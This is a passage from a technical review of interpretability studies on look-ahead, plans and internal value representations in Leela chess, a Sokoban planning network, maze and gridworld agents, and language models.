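It is less clear how often look-ahead produced the solutions the network later dropped. Sandmann and colleagues examined puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first in the second-last layer. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the other links in that head. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. But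 some of the dropped solutions might have come from a simple heuristic, such as trying checks first.

### What the value head predicts

In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. This comparison requires running the network again on the position after each move, which amounts to one step of search outside the network. The result therefore doesn't show that the network represented the correct move as better when it chose the other one.

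In forgotten puzzles, the value head does not predict a win at the puzzle position. Its average winning probability there is 21.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent in solved puzzles. The evidence that value and policy dissociate within a single forward pass therefore comes from the earlier layers, where the correct move ranks first, rather than from the value head.

The low estimate makes sense as a prediction of what Leela will do. The value of a position under a policy π is the average value of the positions that its moves lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

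V(s) = Σₘ π(m|s) V(s after m)

Sandmann and colleagues calculated the right-hand side from Leela's own move probabilities and the value head's estimates one move later. For forgotten puzzles, the result was a winning probability of 23.0 per cent, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6 per cent. More than half of the 23.0 per cent comes from the correct move, to which Leela assigns an average probability of 16.9 per cent. The value head therefore seems to estimate how well Leela's own policy will do, including its mistakes, rather than how good the position is with best play.

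This suggests another explanation for the result of Jenner's test with two checkmates. A weighted average would also stay high after an intervention on one checkmate if the policy's probability moved to the other, so the test alone does not show that Leela computes a maximum.

### Why the training target is not to blame

Leela's policy head is trained to match how often a search visits each move. If the search avoided sacrifices in these positions, the network would be trained to avoid them too. To check whether the search did, Sandmann and colleagues ran it on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. On average, 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

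The positions probably never occurred in training, but if they had, the training target would have favoured the solution. The last layer moves the policy away from this target in 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 per cent of solved ones. The layer seems to apply a correction that usually improves the policy but makes it worse in an unusual kind of position.

In normal play, search fixes most of these errors. The engine finds the correct first move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when it can examine 8 positions, and in 92.0 per cent when it can examine 128. A network without an outside search could not recover the move this way.

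### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the error to a learned preference for safe play. They measured this preference with the same Stockfish terms that McGrath and colleagues used. For a term c, such as the threats that the opponent is making, they calculated how much it changes on average when a layer's policy chooses the move:

Δc = Σₘ π(m|s) [ c(s after m) − c(s) ]

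Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers shift towards moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network against it. They used ordinary positions to find the direction in the activations that most increases a given preference in the final output, then pushed the activations the other way. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats in the second-last layer worked best. It raised the share of solved puzzles in a general set from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, far more than random directions did. It also recovered 71.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles that weren't used to choose the settings.

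The steering direction comes from the network's own output, so pushing against it should make Leela play less safely whether or not the network represents safety as such. The number of solutions that less cautious play recovers is more informative. But steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than remove an override. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, and in 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles the solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice.

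Sandmann and colleagues therefore checked whether steering simply favours these types of move. Terms that distinguish such moves well tended to recover more puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. Three of the four safety terms, including the opponent's threats, still recovered more puzzles than this relationship predicts. They also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one network.

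The preference for safety could be either a heuristic or an evaluation. Leela may have learned a rule against giving up pieces, which it could apply without representing where a move leads. It may instead have learned that positions with a safe king and few enemy threats usually turn out well. In that case, the last layer would be replacing a judgement based on look-ahead with a recalled value, and both would rank outcomes. Δc cannot distinguish these possibilities because the researchers calculate it from the moves, using Stockfish's terms, and not from anything decoded inside the network.

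### The effect of selecting solved puzzles

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela failed because their methods check for one particular line. In a solved puzzle they could look for the correct line, but when Leela fails, it may be following any of a large number of wrong ones. Since Leela plays the correct move in every puzzle they kept, they could not find cases in which it looks ahead correctly but plays something else. Such cases are not rare. Using matching filters, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones, so more than a quarter of the combined set was forgotten.

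The selection also limits how far the probe's 92 per cent accuracy generalises. Every puzzle has one winning move and a nearly forced reply, so there is a single third move to predict. An ordinary position with several reasonable replies may have no single third move, so the figure does not estimate how often Leela looks ahead during a game. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that look-ahead always runs to some extent but has less influence when heuristics are enough to find the move.

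The forgotten puzzles are also a selected group, because some layer of Leela must have ranked the correct move first. Both sets exclude puzzles in which no layer did. Leela may have failed on those because it followed a wrong line and overvalued the result. Such mistakes could be especially useful for finding an internal evaluator. If a researcher could identify the wrong line and lower its represented value, a network that chooses by comparing outcomes should switch to another move. This would require a way to identify the line a network is computing without knowing the answer in advance.

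## A Sokoban agent: reading the planning algorithm from the weights

Researchers can often see which plan a Sokoban network is following, even when the plan is wrong, because the network stores its planned moves in grids that match the board. In chess networks, they can look for a line of play only if they already know which line to expect. They have also traced much of the computation that builds the Sokoban plans to particular weights.

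A standard level is an 8 by 8 grid surrounded by walls, with four boxes and four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues use, the reward is −0.1 for each step, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and 10 for finishing the level. Finishing in T steps therefore usually earns 14 − 0.1T before discounting, or 11 for a solution of 30 steps, the median length in the training levels. Apart from partial successes, this reward only ranks solving the level above failing and short solutions above long ones.

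*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version called DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. Guez and colleagues gave the network no model of how boxes move and no search procedure, and trained it on rewards alone, with a smaller penalty of 0.01 per step. After a billion steps it solved 99 per cent of new levels, while an agent built to simulate futures with a learned model solved 84 per cent. But a network without memory between moves solved 96 per cent, so a high score does not show that the DRC builds up plans over time.

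### Time to think

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour rather than mechanism. One of their criteria was that a planning agent should do better with more time, so they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. When Taufeeque and colleagues replicated the experiment, six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The board does not change during the wait, so the gain must come from the extra computation.

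Much of the benefit of extra thinking time comes from avoiding early mistakes. In one level, the network normally starts by pushing one box a square to the right, then blocks a second box while pushing a third towards its target. With six thinking steps, it moves the third box first, which leaves room for the others. Across the levels that the network solved only with extra thinking time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without that time.

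The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which seems to give it extra time to plan, just as waiting does. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the network went on to make the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. Its plan also improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

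Training could have produced the pacing habit without the network comparing the 0.1 penalty for each step with the benefit of a better plan, by strengthening whatever the network did when its plan was incomplete and the level later turned out well. Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign that the network even represents that it is pacing. They scored a probe for this by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 per cent. The probe scored 31.0 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for always answering "yes".

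### Plans on a grid

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for two concepts in its activations. For each square, one concept is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also take the value "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions show the agent's plan.

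The probes for these concepts used only the 32 activations that one layer holds for one square, yet they did far better than probes given the raw contents of the square. Expanding the input to 3 by 3 squares helped the raw-input probes a good deal but helped the activation probes little. Each square's activations therefore already contain information about the route from elsewhere on the board.

Bush and colleagues also watched plans change. In one level, the network first plans to push a box along an obvious route that is blocked, then switches to a longer route that works. In another, it changes which target it will push a box to. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, its plan predicted its later actions increasingly well. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time around when the probes became accurate.

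Bush and colleagues take the revisions as evidence that the network evaluates its plans. However, this part of their evidence consists of examples, and the network could drop a blocked route without comparing how good the two routes are.

Their interventions provide firmer evidence that the plans affect the network's behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent over 200 levels of each type.

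| Route changed | Directions added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | From the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The agent's own route | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's route | From the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, but the probe's directions did better in every layer. The network's behaviour therefore depends on the plan. These interventions do not show why it normally prefers the short route, because they erase that route rather than make it look worse.

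Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar interventions on hard levels, using a method that changes the activations only as much as necessary. They redirected a box as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Many failures involved pushes that would have left the box stuck. When they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so something in the network must reject bad plans.

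### How the network builds a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for this mechanism in the weights. They found that the network stores planned moves in individual channels, which they call path channels, each for one direction. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

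The network updates its channels by convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square. A kernel of 3 by 3 weights can carry information only one square at a time. Leaving out the layers and gates, the update for direction d at square x is roughly

a_d(x) ← f[ w·a_d(x − d) + w·a_d(x + d) + v·T_d(x) − u·C_d(x) + b_d(x) ]

Here a_d(x) is the activation, x − d and x + d are the squares just before and after x in direction d, and f keeps the result within a fixed range. T_d(x) is activation from paths in other directions that could turn at x, and C_d(x) is the activation of competing directions on the same square. The last term, b_d(x), comes from the board and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

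In a corridor with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the b term starts the plan from both ends by activating "right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 5, from which a push would bring the box onto the target. The two w terms then extend the path forward from the box to square 2 and backward from the target to square 4. One more update fills in square 3 and joins the two halves. Negative contributions at the target stop the path from running past it.

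Most routes also have turns, but the weights that continue a path straight (w) are larger than those that turn it (v), so a path normally goes straight until something stops it. These kernels amount to part of a transition model because they encode where a box will be after each push.

When a path reaches a wall, the network has to replace it with another. In one large level, the path growing backward from the target reaches a junction where it could go straight or turn. It goes straight because the weights for that are larger, then turns a corner and hits a wall. The wall adds negative activation at the end of the path. The same kernels that extended the path now spread this negative activation back along it, until the activation for going straight at the junction weakens and the turn can replace it. The new path then meets the one coming from the box.

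To test this explanation, the researchers made the activation at the wall positive. The network no longer abandoned the bad path, and its plan went through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbouring activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away, but in only 48.9 per cent in channels for nearer moves. Negative activations in the channels for nearer moves also serve other purposes, such as settling competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

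That competition selects one route when more than one works. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so a small advantage grows until only one direction remains active, a mechanism Taufeeque and colleagues call winner-takes-all. They built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down first or right first. Both paths began with similar activations, and within two steps the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both paths stayed active and the network could not select one.

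The inhibition does not apply to the long-term channels, which represent moves further in the future. Without this exception, the network could not plan to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The network holds the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the agent has made the earlier move.

To turn the plan into an action, the network copies the box's path into channels for the agent's movement, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes. It also plans a path from the agent to the box. Another set of channels selects the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the whole grid for the output layers to use.

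### Testing the explanation

The researchers checked these labels by editing channels to make the network take a different action. Editing the four channels that feed the output layers worked in 99.7 per cent of cases, and editing those that pick out the next move worked in 98.9 per cent. High rates are expected so close to the output, so the result for the box-movement channels, which hold the plan itself, is more informative. Editing them worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent for the earlier probe. Editing the agent-movement channels worked in only 53.2 per cent, partly because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

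To test whether the plan depends on memory, the researchers ablated groups of channels by replacing their activations with ones computed in a single step, which removed whatever the channels had built up earlier. Doing this to the 59 planning channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the planning group is larger, they also ablated random sets of 37 planning channels, which still caused a loss of 41.3 per cent. The network evidently relies on plans it develops over several steps, and most of this memory is in the channels the researchers had labelled as planning channels.

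This kind of training also seems to produce the mechanism regularly. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the mutual inhibition. In the main network, the inhibition appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not know what determines when the network leaves one box and moves another. They also report that a seemingly irrelevant change, such as moving the agent by one square, can change which plan the network follows.

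### The dispute over value

A winner-takes-all mechanism picks the stronger path, but the network doesn't necessarily represent that path as better. Taufeeque and colleagues have changed how they describe this.

In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for representations of value by training probes to predict the output of the value head. A probe that saw the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in this output, depending on the layer. The researchers suspect that it counted the squares the agent was going to step on, since the number of remaining steps almost determines the value. Probes that saw one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2 per cent. The researchers inspected these probes' readings by eye and found no pattern corresponding to the values of different plans. This was one of their reasons for concluding, with low confidence, that the network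 does not search.

A 2025 version of the next paper reached a different conclusion. It described the activations in the path channels as analogous to a value function, because they collect information along a path and determine which path the network chooses. It also called the network a mesa-optimizer.

The same version noted that the proposed value function differs from the training reward. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but path strength does not measure a plan's length. The network usually takes short routes anyway, because paths grow one square at a time and a short one tends to connect first.

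To separate a route's length from how quickly the network completes it, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to a target, 13 and 7 squares long. They placed both routes in the network's memory, each with its last two squares missing. Both reached the target, but the longer route arrived with higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won. The longer route needs six more pushes, so it yields about 0.6 less reward. This is a single artificial level in which the researchers supplied most of both routes, but it shows that the competition can favour the worse of two complete routes.

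Taufeeque and colleagues' paper had its present title by December 2025. Neither that title nor the abstract of the version published at a 2026 conference mentions a value function. In the abstract, they claim to have found stored plans, part of a learned transition model, a form of backtracking and a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have not entirely dropped the idea of a value function. An appendix lists four components of a search algorithm, including a value function that determines which plan to choose, and states that parts of the trained network correspond to all four. It also describes the network's "true value" in the level with two routes as a preference for the plan closer to reaching the target. The slides for their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, put the heading "Value function" above the winner-takes-all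 mechanism. They conclude that the network has "sort of a value function" and still call it a mesa-optimizer. The current claim is worded more cautiously, but the proposed mechanism is the same.

### What path strength ranks

Path strength seems to rank routes that work above routes that do not. When a path hits a wall, the negative activation travels back and weakens the choice that led there. Temporal-difference learning similarly passes information about bad results back to earlier states, but it does so by changing weights during training, whereas this network changes activations while it plays.

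The experiment in which researchers changed the activation at a distant wall is the best evidence for this. Raising the strength of a move directly makes the network more likely to choose it, but that would happen whether the strength meant "this leads to a good result" or "do this next". Changing the activation at the wall altered a predicted consequence of the move, and the plan changed accordingly.

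Among routes that do work, path strength looks more like a way of settling competition between moves. In the level with two routes, the winner depended on how nearly complete each path was in the network's memory, which reflects the progress of the computation rather than the future of the board. Both routes lead to the same final position, so only their length affects the reward, and the competition ignored length. The preference for short solutions therefore comes from the speed at which paths grow, and the competition does not require the network to represent a quantity that ranks short solutions above long ones.

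Path strength doesn't clearly provide such a quantity, although it fades with distance as a discounted value does. The fading may sometimes help the network choose short routes, but on boards much larger than those in training, paths fade so much that the network cannot complete them, even when it has only one route. Multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve some of these levels.

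The competition is also local, because it compares directions on one square, whereas a solution to the whole level has to assign four boxes to four targets and move them in a workable order. Nobody has found activations that score such solutions as a whole. In one level, the network keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. We would expect such mistakes if each path could win locally and nothing compared complete solutions.

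The network has a crude internal evaluator if ranking workable routes above blocked ones is enough to count as one. If an evaluator must also rank the workable routes by how good their results are, the evidence so far suggests that the network doesn't have one. Whether the network is a "mesa-optimizer" also depends on which of these definitions is used, because a mesa-optimizer must have an objective that it uses to compare its options.

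Ordinary Sokoban can provide little more evidence on this question, because every target is worth the same and every solution ends with all the boxes in place. A version with higher rewards for some targets would be a better test. If path strength ranked outcomes, a path to a more valuable target should be stronger than an equally long path to a less valuable one, and should sometimes win even when it takes longer to connect. Researchers would have to measure the strengths in the first few updates, before the winning path suppresses the other, because after that the strengths show only which path won.

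## Maze and gridworld agents: locating and moving the represented goal

In Sokoban, researchers changed an agent's route. In mazes, they have also found where a network represents its goal, and moved the represented goal by editing a few activations. The interpretation of this result depends on whether the goal came from the input or from training. A network that receives its target in the input has to represent it just to follow the instruction, but when training fixes the goal, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the representation may show what the network has learned to pursue.

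### Two goals in one maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. It had been trained with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which was placed somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese instead of heading for the top right corner.

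Only one path connects any two squares in these mazes, so there is usually a "decision square" where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. In about 5,200 mazes with such a square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when these distances were short.

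This could mean that the agent weighs two attractive places against each other. But if it ranked them by discounted reward, cheese k steps away would be worth 10γᵏ, and the straight-line distance would not matter. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance did help predict the agent's choice, and suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit. The evidence for this is weak because the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese are closely correlated. Leaving either one out of the prediction lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

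### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the location of the cheese, though the 11 per cent suggests that they carry other information too. With 11 randomly chosen channels, whether the locations matched made little difference to the network's action probabilities.

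The researchers also created a false cheese by setting a single activation in one channel to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the t steps of the shortest path:

P = [ π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁) ]^(1/t)

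In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. P is a per-step probability, not a success rate. An agent with a probability of 0.695 at every step would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6 per cent of the time, although it could leave the path and still arrive. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways to track cheese. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

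A second method used a "cheese vector", the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector encoded how much the agent favours cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode where the cheese is rather than how much the agent favours it.

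### A target is not yet a ranking

These edits are good evidence that the network has a target, meaning a representation of a place that its later layers use to choose moves. A memorised route has no such representation to edit. But a network can have a target without representing how good that place is, just as a satellite navigation system can find the way to an address without representing whether that address is better than any other. Any ranking of the address above everywhere else follows trivially from having a target and could not help the system choose between two addresses.

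Testing whether the network ranks outcomes would require at least two possible goals. For example, a researcher could edit the network's activations to represent two false cheeses at equal distances from the agent, with one activation stronger than the other. If strength represents value, the agent should prefer the cheese with the stronger activation, and should take a longer path to it when the difference in strength is large enough. However, a strong activation might only mean that the network has detected cheese clearly. Training an agent with two foods that earn different rewards, like the unequal targets suggested for Sokoban, would show whether activation strength depends on reward or on how clearly the network detects the food.

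The cheese agent had little reason to learn such a scale, since its mazes contained only one kind of reward. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that plays Heist, a game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The test maze had four arms, with one object in each and no locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Removing the locks makes the keys useless, so this resembles a revaluation test, which the agent failed.

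The same channels responded to all four objects, but with different strengths, which might look like a shared scale of value. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94 per cent of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 per cent of the time.

The activation strengths may track progress through the game instead. Negative activations mark places that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising all the activations therefore makes them resemble those at a later stage, when the green key comes next, though this does not explain why lowering them favours the red key. When the researchers set the activations in three arms to zero, the agent always went into the fourth, whichever objects the other three contained.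 The activations therefore seem to mark places to visit without ranking the objects in them. These results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training.

### What a value head responds to

Unlike these targets, a value head has a graded scale by design. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied what determines the value head's estimates in a CoinRun agent. Because only the coin earns a reward, the value head estimated the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

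They used attribution, which divides an output into contributions from individual activations. If a is the vector of activations in a middle layer and F(a) is the value computed from it, the contribution of activation i is

cᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

The integral scales all the activations up from zero to their actual sizes and measures how much each contributes to the change in value. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). Coins usually contributed positively, and enemies and buzzsaws (spinning blades the agent has to avoid) negatively. Hilton and colleagues call the positive contributions good news and the negative ones bad news.

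The sign of an object's contribution can be misleading when objects always appear together. Suppose the end of the level always has both a coin and a long wall, and the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions are equally accurate in training, so an object's contribution does not show how good or bad the object is on its own.

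The value head also made mistakes when the network misidentified objects. In one frame, its estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted one time step and did not affect the agent's behaviour. But in one level, the agent jumped too far and hit a buzzsaw that an enemy had briefly hidden from view. The network has no memory, so it could not take the buzzsaw into account while it was hidden.

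To check their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues removed the direction for buzzsaws from the activations that the next layer receives. The agent then died on a buzzsaw in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, it died on one in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways.

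The researchers found this direction through its effect on the value head, and removing it changed the agent's actions. But the policy and the value head share these layers, so the edit removed information from both. The policy could use the buzzsaw direction in a rule such as "jump when a buzzsaw is close" without using any estimate of value, so the result doesn't show that the agent chooses actions by their value. A better test would change the estimated value without changing which objects the agent detects.

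### Targets named in the input

The cheese agent had to learn from rewards that cheese was worth reaching, but other maze networks receive a new target with every problem. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each text lists the connections between squares in random order, then the start and the target, and finally the shortest path, which the model learns to write.

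Linear probes could reconstruct the maze from the better model's activations at a single token. On new mazes of the kind it had trained on, its paths ended at the target 99.2 per cent of the time, but only 84.0 per cent of the paths avoided crossing walls. A smaller model, trained on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5 per cent of these mazes but avoided crossing walls in only 37.5 per cent. Reaching the target is therefore weak evidence that a model has planned a possible route.

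The probes do not show whether the models use the maps. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether they do with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a few active features from a large set. They found features for individual connections between squares. Switching one on could make a model act as though the maze had an extra connection, and this worked better than switching one off to remove a connection. In one of their two models, adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases, but removing one never worked because the test needed mazes with more connections than the model could handle.

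Mini and colleagues moved the goal, which corresponds to changing the rewards in the two-room problem. Spies and colleagues changed the map, which corresponds to swapping the doors. No network in either study had to choose between goals of different worth.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out how a six-layer transformer finds paths. The input lists the edges of a 16-node tree, then a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7 per cent of new trees.

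The network works backward from the goal. Suppose the path is 1 → 6 → 4 → 9 and the goal is node 9. The first layer labels each node with its parent's number. The second layer looks up 9 and finds 4, and the third looks up 4 and finds 6, which is the correct first step from the root. With six layers, the network can trace back five edges. To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of each layer's attention head with its output on another tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. Performance hardly changed on paths of up to five edges, as expected if the heads contribute only that node's identity.

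This method gives the network a plan that represents future states, but the network does not need to rank them. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so tracing the path back from the goal involves no choices. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same fact to explain why finding the path from the root requires first tracing it back from the goal.

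On longer paths, the network also builds pieces of path elsewhere in the tree and joins them. When this is not enough, it uses a learned heuristic that favours next nodes with children, since a node without children is a dead end unless it is the goal. This heuristic ranks possible next states without using the goal. It is the closest thing to an evaluation in this network, which combines it with exact look-ahead.

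### A language model in a gridworld

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, applied behavioural tests and probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as text, writes out its reasoning and then moves one square towards a marked goal. Its moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

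The model also succeeded every time when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, it took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, an attraction to keys left over from training competes with the goal in the prompt, even when the model represents that goal accurately.

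To see what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from activations at the end of the prompt. A small neural network probe got about 70 per cent of squares right. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The neural probe's map was coarse. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, but it often missed walls.

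On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's bad moves would have been good ones on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Chance could explain part of this result, because two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally across open space. The share was indeed highest, at 88.4 per cent, in the most open grids in which the model made mistakes. Across all moves, the decoded map also predicted the model's choices less well than the true grid did (82.5 against about 87 per cent).

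A successor, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), separates the two sources of error more carefully. It studies a grid with a key and a door that has 142 possible states, and divides the expected loss from an action into two parts. If E is the average over the states that the agent considers possible, we can write this as

E[maxₐ Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a′)] = ( maxₐ E[Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a′)] ) + ( E[maxₐ Q(s, a)] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a)] )

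where a′ is the action the agent takes. The first bracket is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action given the agent's beliefs. The second is the loss from not knowing the true state. Suppose an agent is 70 per cent sure that the goal is on the left, and that going the right way is worth 1 and the wrong way 0. Going left has an expected loss of 0.3, all from uncertainty. Going right has an expected loss of 0.7, of which 0.4 is belief-action gap.

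Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's next ten moves at once. Their best probe identified the next move 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activations afterwards. But the activations from before the reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, with all five correct 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1 per cent, which is easy to beat because an agent that moves right will often move right again.

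The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent over the same period. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the wider grid and longer plans towards the next action. But the probes read only a few tokens. The model has usually selected a move by the end of its reasoning, so those tokens should encode that move, and the model can still retrieve the layout from earlier tokens.

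It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes detected. The researchers replaced its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and a different move was correct. Replacing them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer always did, but doing this at the tokens that describe the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. In the cheese agent, by contrast, changing one activation often changed its move.

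The closest measure to a value in these experiments is the distance to the goal, since states closer to the goal are better. Probes could estimate this distance to within about three steps, and the best linear probe explained 47 per cent of its variance. But the distance is measured from the agent's current square. To choose a move by its outcome, the model would have to compare the squares it could move to next. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examines something closer to this comparison in language-model agents.

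## Language models: plans for later text

The right word often depends on what comes later in the text. A line of verse may have to lead up to a rhyme, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can choose a later word in advance and write towards it, which researchers call planning, or it can improvise, finding a word that fits only when it needs one. Planning in this sense is a form of look-ahead, like Leela's use of the third move. A model that plans might choose the later word by comparing how good the resulting texts would be, or it might simply retrieve one that fits.

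### Why next-word training rewards preparation

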